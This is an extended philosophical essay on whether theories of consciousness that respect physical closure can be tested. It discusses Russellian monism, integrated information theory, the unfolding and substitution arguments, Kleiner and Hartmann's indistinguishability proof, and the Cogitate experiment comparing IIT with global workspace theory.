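Howell's argument depends on the assumption that a quality could feel the same but have different effects. Mørch denies this in *Phenomenal Powers*. She holds that felt qualities bring about their effects because of how they feel, so pain must make whoever feels it try to avoid it, unless something interferes.

Mørch's main argument is that if pain makes people do anything because of how it feels, it seems inconceivable that it would make them try to prolong it. Physical causes are different, since anyone can conceive of one billiard ball hitting another without moving it. Someone who felt pain for the first time could also predict that it would make her try to avoid it, without first observing a regular pattern. Mørch thinks masochists are no exception, because they pursue pain for an accompanying pleasure or some other motive.

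If she is right, a pain that attracted people by its feel would be impossible, which answers James's puzzle about why pain goes with avoidance. But the match between how an experience feels and what it does must also hold at the level of particles. By closure, the particles in a burned hand, arm and brain already determine that the hand withdraws. If pain has a power beyond theirs, closure fails. If its power is only the sum of theirs, a Russellian monist needs to explain why particles whose experiences presumably aren't pains always combine into a pain when their combined motion is a withdrawal.

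Mørch admits that it is less clear what the experience of red does by its nature than what pain does. It might have effects only together with beliefs, such as the belief that red means danger. It might produce beliefs about the world, as the philosopher Harold Langsam has argued, or it might have a motivating force so weak that stronger feelings always override it. In the button experiment, the subject presses because of her instructions and would have pressed for green just as readily if told to, so nothing about the look of red seems to require a press. Mørch also limits her claim to feelings necessitating efforts or acts of will, and she accepts that nobody can see in the same way why an effort moves a finger.

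Howell had anticipated a view of this kind. He conceded that his exclusion argument fails if the feel of a property necessitates what it does, but he thought that accepting this would undermine the usual case for Russellian monism. People usually come to the view because they find zombies conceivable and infer that zombies are possible. Yet a mind with feelings and no physical effects also seems conceivable, as Descartes thought, and this view implies that such a mind is impossible. If conceivable things can be impossible, a physicalist can say the same about zombies. Mørch would answer that pain with the wrong effects isn't conceivable. That is persuasive for agony but much less so for a shade of red, and nobody knows whether it holds for whatever an electron feels.

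Goff (2018), in *Revelation, Consciousness+ and the Phenomenal Powers View*, also criticises Mørch's proposal and notes that introspection doesn't seem to show that conscious states are essentially causal.

### Carroll's happy and sad electrons

Carroll raises a difficulty from particle physics. Panpsychists sometimes compare consciousness to electric charge, but an electron's charge never changes, while conscious states do. Carroll therefore asks whether a single electron could be in either of two mental states, which he calls "happy" and "sad", while its physical state stayed the same.

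If they were real, extra states of this kind would show up in experiments. When two photons collide and produce an electron and a positron, physicists calculate the rate by adding a contribution from each state in which the pair could emerge. The electron has two possible spin states and so does the positron, which gives four combinations:

rate ∝ |A₁|² + |A₂|² + |A₃|² + |A₄|²,

where each A is the quantum amplitude for one combination. Suppose that the collision could produce a happy pair or a sad pair equally easily. There would then be eight terms instead of four, and pairs would appear twice as often. Measured rates leave no room for the extra terms. Physicists confirmed by the same kind of counting that quarks come in three varieties, called colours, because collisions produce them about three times as often as a single variety would allow.

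Atoms would be different too. The lowest electron orbital in an atom holds two electrons, one for each spin state. If electrons could also be happy or sad, the orbital would hold four, and beryllium, a metal with four electrons, would presumably be an inert gas like helium.

Carroll sees two ways to avoid this problem. One is that all electrons share the same mental state, such as happiness. The rates would then stay the same, but the mental state would make no difference to how anything behaves. The other is that mental states don't count in the way physical states do, in which case someone needs to explain what they are like.

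Russellian monists answer that an electron's inner nature is not an additional state. If some quality is what negative charge is in itself, then an electron with that charge already has the quality, and a physicist who has counted the electron's charge and spin states has counted them all. There would still be only two spin states even if they had different inner natures. This answer removes the conflict with experiment, and it largely accepts Carroll's first way out.

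His argument does restrict which versions of the view could be true. In Howell's third world, some electrons could have red as the ground of their charge and others green, with no other difference between them. If that were a difference between states in quantum theory, the measured rates would show that our world is not like this. A Russellian monist could insist that only differences physicists can describe matter in the theory, but it is simpler to suppose that all electrons have the same inner nature. In that case, seeing red must differ from seeing green only in which particles are present, what states they are in and how they are arranged, all of which physicists can describe.

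### Simpson's cosmic mind

Simpson (2024), in *Cosmopsychism and the Laws of Physics*, disputes Carroll's claim that a fundamental mind must either change the laws of physics or have no influence. He accepts closure and leaves the laws unchanged, but rejects an assumption he finds in Carroll's physicalism, that the laws operate without goals.

His argument is a trilemma about what laws are:

- If laws govern matter from outside, it is hard to explain why they are so finely tuned for life without a divine lawmaker.
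- If laws are only the best summary of what happens, then human standards help to decide which summary is best, so the laws depend on human minds.
- If laws express the powers of things, then powers are directed at their effects, and nature has goals after all.

Simpson chooses the third option. He adopts Bohmian mechanics, an interpretation of quantum theory in which particles always have definite positions and a wave function determines how they move. He takes the wave function to represent a single power that belongs to the cosmos as a whole. He suggests that if the cosmos directs its particles towards life and complexity, it resembles a conscious organism more than a machine. Since he attributes the mind to the whole and not to each electron, he does not have to posit happy and sad electrons.

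None of the three options leads as directly to a fundamental mind as Simpson suggests. The first depends on disputed arguments about fine-tuning. In the second, people choose how to summarise the facts, but that doesn't show that the facts themselves involve minds. On the third option, the philosopher George Molnar, whom Simpson cites, thought that physical powers are directed at their effects but saw no reason to call particles conscious. Simpson also grants that he has yet to explain how a cosmic mind relates to the minds of people and animals, so he can't yet say what the subject's experience of red contributes when she moves her finger to press the button.

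### Predictions that rivals share

Goff accepts that at least some forms of materialism, panpsychism and dualism are empirically equivalent. Suppose neuroscientists discovered that consciousness always accompanies a high degree of integrated information, a measure of how far a system works as a single whole. A materialist would say that consciousness is integrated information, a panpsychist that conscious particles combine when integration is high enough, and a dualist that a special law produces consciousness at that level. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, accept the same about a form of idealism on which nature consists of experience and physicists describe how it behaves.

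Goff therefore chooses between the theories on philosophical grounds. He counts one basic kind of thing in materialism, one in panpsychism and two in dualism, and then rules out materialism with arguments such as the zombie argument. But panpsychism still needs an account of how particles' experiences combine, which the count leaves out. If that account requires special laws, panpsychism loses its supposed advantage in simplicity over dualism.

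Russellian monists sometimes present their agreement with physics as an advantage, and it does protect them from refutation by physicists. But physicalists and epiphenomenalists predict the same experimental results, so confirming the Core Theory, however precisely, doesn't make Russellian monism more probable relative to either rival.

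## The unfolding and substitution arguments against testing theories by reports

Physicalists, panpsychists and dualists can agree about every experimental result. *The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) argued that even a neuroscientific theory with precise mathematics can face the same problem. Its main target was integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed in 2004.

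### A map from physical states to experiences

Tononi started from experience rather than the brain. He and his colleagues list properties that they think every experience has, such as being a unified whole, and infer what a physical system must be like to have them. The result is a calculation that takes as input the system's present state and a table giving the probability that each possible state leads to each other state. Its output specifies which parts of the system are conscious, what they experience, and how much consciousness they have, expressed as a number called Φ (phi). Roughly, Φ measures how much the present state of the whole reveals about its past and future beyond what the separate parts reveal. If signals between the parts flow only one way, Φ is zero, and IIT implies that the whole has no experience.

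Kleiner (2019), in *Mathematical Models of Consciousness*, defines closure for theories of this kind. A theory describes the physical as closed if it allows exactly the physical histories that the underlying physics allows. IIT meets this condition because its calculation takes the table of transitions as given and maps physical states to experiences without changing the table. Kleiner therefore asks how brain scans could test this map if physics alone determines what every scan will show.

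So far the map works only for toy systems. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, point out that nobody has calculated Φ for any real physical system. Φ isn't well defined for a brain, because calculating it requires the next state to depend only on the present state, which isn't the case in the usual models of the brain. IIT also assumes separate units that change in discrete steps, whereas the Core Theory describes continuous fields. IIT doesn't conflict with closure, but nobody has yet connected it to fundamental physics.

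### Unfolding a two-unit network

Signals can travel back to the units they came from in a recurrent network, but not in a feedforward one. The unfolding argument rests on theorems showing that networks of either kind can approximate any relation between inputs and outputs to any desired accuracy.

A network of two units, each on (1) or off (0), shows how this can work. At every tick, the first unit comes on if both units were on (an AND gate), and the second comes on if at least one was on (an OR gate). From the state 10, the network goes to 01 and stays there. Three pairs of gates in a row, each reading only the pair before it, can imitate three ticks without feedback. The last pair ends up in the same state as the original network. Imitating a thousand ticks would take two thousand gates, so the method is wasteful, but it works for any recurrent network over any finite time.

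Perhaps, then, Φ measures economy. Hanson and Walker (2019), in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, rule this out with a copy of the same size. They replace the AND gate with a unit that merely copies its own last state. The OR gate still reads both units, but the first unit no longer receives anything from the second. Each state of the original has a counterpart in the copy:

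| Original (AND, OR) | Next state | Counterpart in the copy (COPY, OR) | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 11 | 11 | 01 | 01 |
| 10 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
| 01 | 01 | 11 | 11 |

Suppose one bulb lights whenever the original is in state 01, and another lights whenever the copy is in the counterpart state, 11. If both networks start in 10, both bulbs are dark at first, come on after one tick and stay on. Someone who sees only the bulbs can't tell which network is which.

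Φ does distinguish them. In the 2014 version of IIT, it depends on how much information is lost by cutting the connections in one direction, using the cut that loses the least information. In the copy, no connections run from the second unit to the first, so a cut in that direction loses nothing and Φ is zero. In the original, Φ is above zero in every state the network can reach. Hanson and Walker conclude that Φ depends on arbitrary labels for the states, and that a good measure of consciousness would ignore them. But the two networks also differ in their wiring, which is what IIT is about. As *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains, IIT implies that a silicon chip with the same causal structure as a brain would have the same consciousness, while a feedforward copy has a quite different structure.

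Doerig and colleagues imagine a surgeon who replaces the recurrent sound-processing areas of a patient's brain with a feedforward implant. The implant sends the same signals to the rest of the brain, so the patient still says that she hears the drizzle of the rain. IIT implies that her experience of sound has changed, but she will never report the change. Under IIT, a system's reports could also be wrong about what it is experiencing. An engineer could add a recurrent device to a feedforward network, then add feedforward layers after it that exactly undo its effect on the signal. With the right device, the system would report seeing a cat when, according to IIT, it was smelling ham.

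If IIT's supporters accept that a feedforward copy of a conscious system is conscious, IIT is false. If they deny it, they rely on a difference that no report could reveal, and Doerig and colleagues think this puts IIT outside science.

The copy differs physically from the original, so it is not a zombie in Chalmers's sense. Engineers can build small copies of this kind, so no one needs to argue that they are possible. The difficulty comes from closure. The wiring determines the report, and the experience IIT assigns to the wiring has no further influence on the report.

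Doerig and colleagues thought that functionalist theories escape the unfolding argument. In global workspace theory, for example, consciousness depends on information becoming available to many processes, and a feedforward network can make it available by copying it from layer to layer. But an enormous table listing a reply to every possible question could give the same reports without making information available to any other process. A functionalist who says that the table is unconscious faces the same problem as IIT.

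### Prediction, inference and substitution

Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, turned the argument into a dilemma for nearly every theory. They separate two things that happen in an experiment. A prediction is what the theory implies about the subject's experience, given data about her insides, such as a brain scan. An inference is what the experimenter concludes about her experience from her reports. If i is the internal data and r the report, the theory fails when

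inf(r) ∉ pred(i),

which means that the inferred experience is not among those the theory predicts. If the theory predicts red or orange from a scan and the subject reports red, it passes. If she reports green, either the theory or the inference is wrong.

Usually researchers assume that internal data and reports are independent, in the sense that the insides of a system could differ while its reports stayed the same. Kleiner and Hoel show what follows:

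1. System A has internal data i and gives report r.
2. The theory makes more than one prediction, so there is other internal data, i′, for which it predicts something incompatible with its prediction for A.
3. By independence, there could be a system B with internal data i′ that also gives report r.
4. Since the reports are the same, the experimenter infers the same experience in both systems.
5. That experience can't fit both predictions, so either the theory or the inference is wrong about at least one of the systems.

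The same reasoning applies to every possible report. Kleiner and Hoel conclude that either every inference from reports is wrong or the theory is already falsified, even if nobody ever builds B. Their claim about every inference is too strong unless experimenters must interpret all systems by the same rule. For example, "I see red" might be true when a woman says it and false when a machine imitating her says it.

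Their second theorem covers theories on which the report fixes the internal data that the theory uses. For example, a behaviourist might hold that seeing red is just being disposed to report red. The prediction then agrees with the inference whatever the subject says, so unless the theory fails from the start, no experiment can falsify it.

Ganesh (2020), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, replied with a proof that no such swaps exist for a broad class of functionalist theories. This protects those theories from the first theorem but may expose them to the second. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) makes the point by replacing a program with the shortest program that computes the same function. If a theory's prediction changes, the swap produces a mismatch. If the prediction stays the same, it doesn't depend on the details of the original program, and the theory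 only restates what the outputs already showed.

Kleiner and Hoel allowed for theories on which internal data and reports constrain each other loosely, but they knew of none. They used closure to explain why other sciences don't have this problem. A physicist who tests a theory of temperature can measure the motion of molecules and, separately, read a thermometer that responds to temperature. In consciousness research, the subject's physical state determines both the scan and the report, and experience has no separate influence on either.

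An identity theorist would object that temperature is also fixed by the motion of molecules, and that experience affects reports just as temperature affects thermometers. But a physicist can expose a rigged thermometer by using a different kind of thermometer, whereas reports of experience have no such independent check. Kleiner and Hoel suggest that a theory could escape the dilemma by rejecting closure, because it would then predict physical events themselves. Kleiner and Hartmann later proved more generally that no experiment can distinguish between theories that obey closure.

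### Testing on people first

IIT's supporters object to starting from the feedforward copy. *A Non-equilibrium Thermodynamic Framework of Consciousness* (2020) reports that they start from human consciousness and use what they know about the recurrent structure beneath it. *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), a SelfAwarePatterns blog post about one such defence, says the defenders think it fair to count a human's known internal structure as evidence when comparing her with a black box. On this approach, researchers identify which brain features accompany experience in people, whose reports they have reason to trust, and then extend the result to other systems.

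This is a good reply to one premise of the unfolding argument, that researchers can't treat brain activity as a sign of consciousness in advance because they are still trying to explain how the two are linked. Once reports have established a link in people, brain activity can be evidence where reports are missing. Doctors already use it this way by stimulating the brain with a magnetic pulse and recording the electrical response. In deep sleep or under anaesthesia, the response is simple and stays near the site of the pulse, while in conscious people it is more varied and spreads further. A score based on this difference, the perturbational complexity index, helps doctors assess brain-injured patients.

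The method is less helpful in deciding whether IIT is right about the feedforward copy. Barrett and colleagues note that the index is a proxy for Φ, not an approximation to it, and that the results also fit weaker versions of IIT and arguably the global workspace theory. In people, recurrent wiring and the functions it performs occur together. Doerig and colleagues suggest that brains are recurrent because feedforward networks usually need many more neurons and wouldn't fit in a skull. If so, Φ could be a reliable sign of consciousness in humans even if consciousness depends on function. The copy has the function without the wiring, so evidence from people, who have both, doesn't settle whether the copy is conscious.

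Kleiner and Hoel reject the restriction to humans. They say it treats other animals' behaviour as uninformative, even when a complex animal acts as if in pain and a theory predicts that it feels nothing. This objection is too harsh, since someone can give an octopus's behaviour some weight while giving less to that of a machine built to imitate people. They also argue that substitutions may be possible inside human brains, for example if a magnetic pulse changed the internal data without changing the report. This would be a more serious problem for IIT, because the report would come from a person. Whether pulses can change a theory's prediction that much is an empirical question.

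### Causal power in a theory that changes nothing

IIT's supporters can't simply accept that experience has no effects, because they hold that to exist physically is to have causal power. *The Causal Efficacy of Consciousness* (2020) points out that, on this view, an experience without effects would not exist. In *Only what exists can cause* (2022), Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues go further, explaining the presence of consciousness by a maximum of causal power in the brain and holding that a person, rather than her neurons or atoms, causes her willed actions.

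The claim is consistent with the mathematics because of how IIT defines "causal power". *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) defines a system's power over itself in terms of conditional probabilities, such as how likely each next state would be if someone put the system in a given state. The calculation starts from a table that already contains these probabilities. For the AND and OR gates, the table covers everything the network will ever do, and a positive Φ adds no transition to it. IIT's claim is therefore about whether the whole or its parts count as the cause. Like Saad's dualism, it changes what does the causing but not which physical events occur, so it is compatible with the version of closure that doesn't mention causes.

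Whether it fits with closure as a claim about causes depends on what an experience is. *The Causal Efficacy of Consciousness* distinguishes three readings of IIT:

- The experience is the brain's irreducible causal structure. The paper doubts that this would give experience any power that the neurons lack.
- The experience is distinct from that structure but depends on the physical. Kim's exclusion argument then applies.
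- The experience is more fundamental than the physical, and closure is false.

The paper argues that science has not ruled out the third reading, since neuroscientists lack a complete model even of a worm with 302 neurons. But IIT's mathematics contains no law by which experience could change what neurons do.

In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) conclude that IIT makes consciousness epiphenomenal. The existence of feedforward copies alone doesn't establish this. An electric motor could turn the same wheels as a petrol engine, but in a petrol car the engine still turns them. If the subject's experience is the causal structure of her recurrent brain, it can help move her finger even though a different structure could have moved it.

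Herzog and colleagues also argue that IIT undermines its own axioms, because people know about the properties of experience through reports that they would have no reason to trust if IIT is true. A feedforward copy of Tononi, like Chalmers's zombie twin, would write down the same axioms and would be wrong according to IIT. Tononi could give Chalmers's answer, that his evidence is his experience, not his reports of it.

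## Kleiner and Hartmann's proof that theories obeying closure cannot be told apart

The unfolding and substitution arguments compare a person with another system, such as a feedforward copy, and a critic can answer that the other system doesn't count. In *The Closure of the Physical is Unscientific*, Kleiner and Hartmann (2021) proved a result that doesn't require a second system. If two theories of consciousness leave the physical account of the world unchanged, they imply the same data in every experiment to which both apply, so no experiment can show which is right. In February 2023 they released a revised version under a milder title, *The Closure of the Physical, Consciousness and Scientific Practice*, and changed the abstract to say that a fundamental flaw underlies "many" experiments on consciousness to date, rather than "most".

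### From unchanged histories to the embedding condition

Kleiner's 2019 definition counts a model of consciousness as treating the physical as closed if the model allows exactly the physical histories that physics allows. Suppose physics allows a certain neuron either to fire or to stay silent in the next millisecond. A model on which firing comes with a flash of red, and silence with no experience, allows both histories and so treats the physical as closed. A model on which the brain's present state always comes with pain, and the pain always makes the neuron fire, rules out the silent history. A third model, on which pain only raises the chance of firing from 50 to 60 per cent, allows both histories and so meets the definition, although it violates the chance form of closure. Where physics assigns probabilities to histories, the definition therefore also has to require that the model leave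 those probabilities unchanged.

The 2021 paper works with events instead of histories. For any theory T, let P_T be the set of descriptions of physical events that happen in the actual world according to T, such as the firing of certain neurons. Let N be the set of descriptions of all the physical events that natural science explains, predicts or otherwise determines. Nobody knows everything in N, and it changes as science advances, so Kleiner and Hartmann treat it as a variable whose value never matters. A theory obeys closure if there is a function

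ι: P_T → N

that matches each event in the theory with an event in natural science and never matches two events with the same one. The function may change the language of a description but not its content. A theorist's phrase "the lamp's colour became available throughout the brain" might correspond to a neuroscientist's list of regions and firing rates.

This is the embedding condition, and the clause about content is mainly what makes it restrictive. Requiring only a one-to-one function would exclude almost nothing, because someone could match neurons one-to-one with raindrops if there were enough raindrops.

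Kleiner and Hartmann derive the condition from causal closure, roughly as follows:

1. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause.
2. So if anything explains a physical event, natural science can eventually explain it.
3. The same goes for predicting an event or determining it in some other way.
4. A theory of consciousness explains, predicts or determines the physical events in P_T.
5. So natural science can do the same for each of those events, and each has a counterpart in N.

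For the second step they rely on Kim's remark about explaining physical events and on a similar one by Frank Jackson about bodily movements. They add in a footnote that the step works only if "physical" excludes new physical entities whose effects the physical sciences can't explain.

A theory can meet the embedding condition without obeying weak closure. Saad's dualism does so because it denies weak closure but changes no physical event. The theorem therefore covers some theories that reject closure as a claim about causes, along with epiphenomenalism, Russellian monism, IIT, and the usual forms of functionalism and identity theory.

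### The proof

Two theories are empirically indistinguishable if they agree about the possible results of every experiment. Researchers on consciousness collect results such as brain scans, spoken words, button presses and changes in pupil size. They have to store or transmit any result before they can analyse it. The store may be a hard disk, ink on paper or the sound waves of a spoken word, and a pulse in a cable counts as very brief storage.

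Physical events determine the data on a storage device, as magnetisation does on a disk. Let d be the function that maps a set of physical events to the data on the device. This requires no assumption about what caused the events. Even if an immaterial soul had magnetised the disk, the magnetisation would still determine the data.

The proof needs two properties of d. First, describing the same events in another language leaves the data unchanged. Second, if a set of descriptions already includes everything that fixes the data, adding further descriptions leaves the data unchanged too. The proof then goes as follows:

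1. Take two theories that obey closure, with physical events P₁ and P₂, and any experiment to which both apply.
2. Both theories must accept the physical events that make up the storage device, since otherwise the experiment could not take place.
3. Translate P₁ into the language of natural science. The data stay the same.
4. The translated events are part of N. Add the rest of N, and the data still stay the same.
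5. Do the same with P₂.
6. Both theories therefore imply the data that natural science implies.

In symbols,

d(P₁) = d(ι₁(P₁)) = d(N) = d(ι₂(P₂)) = d(P₂).

A better scanner would not help, because its records would also be physical events in N.

The proof is weakest between its second and fourth steps. A theory might imply that there is a disk but not whether it stores a 0 or a 1, while N implies that it stores a 1. Adding the rest of N would then change what the theory implies. Kleiner and Hartmann avoid this by requiring the smaller set to include all the events that determine the data. No actual theory of consciousness describes hard disks, so a theory can meet this requirement only if it is combined with whatever physicists say about everything it leaves out. Most researchers would be happy to add that to their theories.

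The proof also compares theories only by which results are possible, so it overlooks differences in how likely those results are. A fair coin and a biased one can both produce any sequence of heads and tails, but people can tell them apart by tossing them often enough. This is easy to fix because the function ι preserves the content of a description, including any probabilities in it, so two theories that obey closure also agree about how likely each result is.

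The theorem applies to stored evidence, so at most it leaves out what a scientist who is her own subject is acquainted with at a single moment. She has an experience before anyone records it, and Kleiner allows that data might at first consist of differences in one's own experience. But to compare Monday's trial with Tuesday's, she needs a memory of Monday's, and if closure holds, that memory depends on a physical trace.

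### A workspace theory and a higher-order theory

In Baars's global workspace theory, according to *Insights into conscious cognitive information processing*, only the most significant information enters the workspace, which holds a limited amount for a few seconds. In the neuronal version, information becomes conscious when the brain suddenly amplifies it and broadcasts it among distant regions, especially the prefrontal cortex. Supporters of the theory call this amplification "ignition".

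*Consciousness in humans and non-human animals* describes a classification by the philosopher Ned Block in which higher-order theories form a separate family. On these theories, a mental state is conscious only if its owner also represents herself as being in it. For the subject in the button experiment to experience red, her brain must represent the lamp and also represent, in some form, that she is seeing red.

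Suppose she now has two buttons, one for "I saw red" and one for "I saw nothing", and a theorist from each camp accepts the same complete account of her brain. In the first trial, her brain broadcasts the information about the lamp and forms the higher-order representation. In the second, it broadcasts the information but forms no higher-order representation, and the signals to her hand make her press "I saw nothing".

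| Trial | Brain events that both theorists accept | Data on the disk | Workspace theory | Higher-order theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Broadcast and higher-order representation | "I saw red" | She saw red, and her answer is right | She saw red, and her answer is right |
| 2 | Broadcast only | "I saw nothing" | She saw red, and her answer is wrong | She saw nothing, and her answer is right |

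The theories disagree about whether she experienced anything in the second trial, but they agree about what is on the disk.

Most researchers would count the second trial against the workspace theory, because the theory implies that the subject is wrong about her own experience. They would be assuming that people in normal conditions report their experiences correctly. The theory and this assumption together imply that she will press "I saw red", so the trial shows that at least one of them is false. The theory alone implies only that she will press "I saw nothing", as the physical account does.

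Kleiner and Hartmann say that the possible data remain the same whatever predictions researchers derive with extra assumptions. This is correct, but scientists nearly always test theories together with extra assumptions. The assumption about reports is unusual only because nobody can check it independently.

Rosseinsky (2015), in *The measurement of consciousness*, describes a case in which a similar assumption would mislead researchers. An early visual area encodes a scene in fine detail and passes a coarser version to a later area, which controls what the person can report. One theory associates her experience with the early area, so she sees more than she can report. The other associates it with the later area, so she can report everything she sees. Her reports and neural activity are the same on both theories. Researchers who assume that people can report every detail of their experience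 will choose the second theory only because their assumption excludes the first.

Comparing seeing with imagining would not help. Suppose both areas contribute to experience, and imagining a scene activates only the later one. The imagined scene would then lack the fine detail, but the person couldn't report the difference, because the detail never reaches the area that controls her reports. Researchers who trusted her reports would conclude that the two experiences were equally detailed and that the early area did not contribute to experience.

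### Theories that are wrong about the brain

Both theorists in the two-button example were right about every neuron, but real theories include claims about the brain that could be false. Suppose a theory predicts a burst of activity that never happens. The burst is then in P_T but has no counterpart in N, so the theory fails the embedding condition, even though its supporters may never have doubted closure. The condition does not distinguish a mistake about the brain from a claim that something outside physics acts on it, and the theorem applies only to theories that are right about the physical events they mention.

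Kleiner and Hartmann accept that theories may be wrong about physical events and that experiments may help to show this. But they argue that if all the theories accept the same underlying physics, the results will be the same whichever theory is true. A researcher who discovers that the burst never happens has learned something about brains, but would have made the same discovery if experience went with broadcasting, with higher-order representation or with nothing at all.

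That is a good answer about the link between brain and experience. But it still allows experiments to refute theories as their supporters state them, so the paper's conclusion about a "major flaw" in existing experiments is too strong. How much those experiments can establish depends on which claims they test.

### The Cogitate experiment

The largest test so far compared IIT with the global neuronal workspace theory. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) report the results for the Cogitate consortium in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Supporters of both theories, including Tononi for IIT and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene for the workspace theory, agreed in advance with neutral researchers on the design, the predictions and what would count as failure. Only the neutral researchers collected and analysed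 the data.

The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes. Each category had 20 examples, shown from the front, left or right for 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds. Participants had to spot two particular targets in each block, such as one face and one object, so most of the pictures needed no response. The researchers scanned 120 participants with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which locates brain activity well but is slow, and another 102 with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which is fast but less precise about location. The remaining 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls.

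IIT's supporters expect the physical basis of consciousness to lie mainly at the back of the cortex, while the workspace theory gives a central role to the prefrontal cortex. The consortium tested three pairs of predictions:

| Question | IIT's prediction | Workspace theory's prediction | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is there information about what the person sees? | Mostly at the back of the cortex | In the prefrontal cortex as well | Both areas distinguished faces from objects, but only the back reliably distinguished left, right and front views |
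| What happens while a picture stays in view? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | The prefrontal cortex ignites when the picture appears and again when it disappears | 25 of 657 electrodes at the back tracked the duration, and none of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both bursts |
| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, with one another, for as long as the experience lasts | Visual areas and the prefrontal cortex, briefly | The planned analysis supported neither prediction |

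For the first question, the researchers trained a computer program to tell from brain activity what a participant was looking at. The program distinguished faces from objects more than 95 per cent of the time using electrodes at the back of the cortex, and about 70 per cent of the time using prefrontal electrodes, where chance was 50 per cent. For the direction of a face, where chance was 33 per cent, it reached about 95 per cent with the electrodes at the back but found no sign of the direction in the prefrontal recordings. With MEG recordings of the prefrontal cortex, its accuracy on direction was 35 per cent, and some of that signal may have leaked from areas further back.

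Weak instruments are unlikely to explain the missing second burst, because 99 of the same prefrontal electrodes responded when a picture of any kind appeared, and electrodes elsewhere recorded responses at both the start and the end. The failure of IIT's third prediction is less certain, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that mattered most for it. An exploratory analysis found brief connections between visual areas and the prefrontal cortex, as the workspace theory had predicted. The consortium declined to name a winner.

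All three pairs of predictions are about where and when activity occurs in the brain. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical or computational core of either theory is hard to test directly. They add that a theory's supporters could respond to bad results by proposing a different place in the brain and keeping the core. For example, supporters of IIT could keep the theory if experience turned out to depend on the front of the cortex, provided Φ was highest there.

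The results bear on experience only given further assumptions. When a picture disappears, the participant presumably stops seeing it and starts seeing a blank screen. If every change of experience requires ignition in the prefrontal cortex, the absence of ignition at that moment is a problem for the workspace theory. Similarly, participants presumably saw which way the faces were looking, although this couldn't be detected from the prefrontal electrodes. Hardly anyone would doubt these assumptions, but the recordings didn't confirm them. A supporter of the workspace theory could insist that the participants were not conscious of the blank screen, and no recording could prove her wrong.

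Even a complete recording of brain activity would leave the main disagreement open. Suppose neuroscientists recorded every impulse in a participant's brain while she looked at a face for 1.5 seconds, and found steady activity at the back and a single burst at the front. IIT's supporters could say that the steady activity is her experience of the face. Supporters of the workspace theory could accept the same recording and say that the burst put the face into her experience, because their theory allows an experience to begin with ignition and continue without further prefrontal activity until the next update.

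The experiment also couldn't separate the workspace theory from some higher-order theories. Some higher-order theories hold that the prefrontal cortex supplies the content of visual experience, while others hold that it only makes content elsewhere in the brain conscious. The first kind shares the workspace theory's prediction about where the information is, so the missing signs of direction count against both. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that we can therefore learn more from the experiment about measurements than about the theories. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Minimal Set of Questions for Theories of Consciousness*, suggest that direct comparisons have also been difficult because researchers designed the theories to explain different things.

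Tests of the two theories are continuing in animals. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes planned experiments on monkeys and mice. Ferrante and colleagues expect animal studies to complement their own data, which lack recordings from single neurons. Such recordings could refute more claims about the brain, but by Kleiner and Hartmann's theorem they could not distinguish between theories that agreed about every neuron.

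### Experience as one of the physical events

Kleiner gave an informal version of the stored-data argument in an appendix to the 2019 paper, concluding that the result of an experiment is independent of how experience arises from physical processes. An identity theorist will say that this wrongly makes experience sound irrelevant. If the experience of red is the broadcast of information through the subject's brain, then it belongs to the physical events that lead to the press, and without it the disk would probably have stored something else.

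The identity theorist is right that experience can help fix the record. But suppose a second identity theorist says the experience of red is the higher-order representation, not the broadcast. The two theorists agree that both processes occur and agree about what each does. They differ only in how they translate "her experience of red" into the language of neuroscience. The embedding condition permits either translation, and the data are the same under both. Rosseinsky makes the same point about the two visual areas, that identity theory doesn't reveal which area's activity is the experience.

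The objection has more force against a second argument in Kleiner's appendix, which concerns communication. One person tries to tell another about an experience by sending a message through a physical channel, such as sound waves. By closure, physics alone determines the channel's state, so that state doesn't depend on the experience. The message that arrives depends only on the channel, so it doesn't either. Kleiner concludes that if closure holds, people can't communicate about experience and so can't study it scientifically. The argument works if experience is outside physics, but if experience is brain activity, the sound waves do depend on it. Kleiner offered the argument as a remark that still needed checking for hidden assumptions.

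Functionalists, unlike identity theorists, can make the disagreement testable. They can define "the experience of red" as the state that red things cause and that enables a person to say she saw red, and researchers can then look for that state. In the second trial with two buttons, the broadcast occurred but the subject still said that she saw nothing, so the broadcast alone was not that state. Under this definition, the two theories make incompatible claims about a physical fact, and at most one meets the embedding condition.

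The theorem is even less of a problem for illusionists, because two illusionists who agree about every physical event have nothing left to disagree about.

The functionalist's definition has the drawback of ruling out, without evidence, the theory that a person sees more detail than she can report. And anyone who agrees with Kim that no list of causes and effects defines the way red looks will say that researchers who found the functionalist's state had found what causes reports of red, but not necessarily the experience.

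### The comparison with temperature

Kleiner and Hartmann say in a footnote that their proof doesn't imply that theories of temperature are untestable, even though the motion of molecules fixes every thermometer reading. They point out that physicists first studied temperature in thermodynamics, without referring to molecules, and related it to molecules only later, in statistical physics. They also say that in statistical physics the state of the molecules depends on the temperature, so different theories of temperature require different arrangements of molecules.

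The second point is easiest to see in molecules that have only two possible energies. At temperature T, the number of molecules with the higher energy, divided by the number with the lower, is

e^(−E/kT),

where E is the difference between the two energies and k is a constant of nature. If E equals kT at 300 kelvin, about room temperature, there are about 37 molecules with the higher energy for every 100 with the lower. At 600 kelvin there are about 61. Someone who said that a sample with a ratio of 37 to 100 was at 600 kelvin would be contradicting statistical physics.

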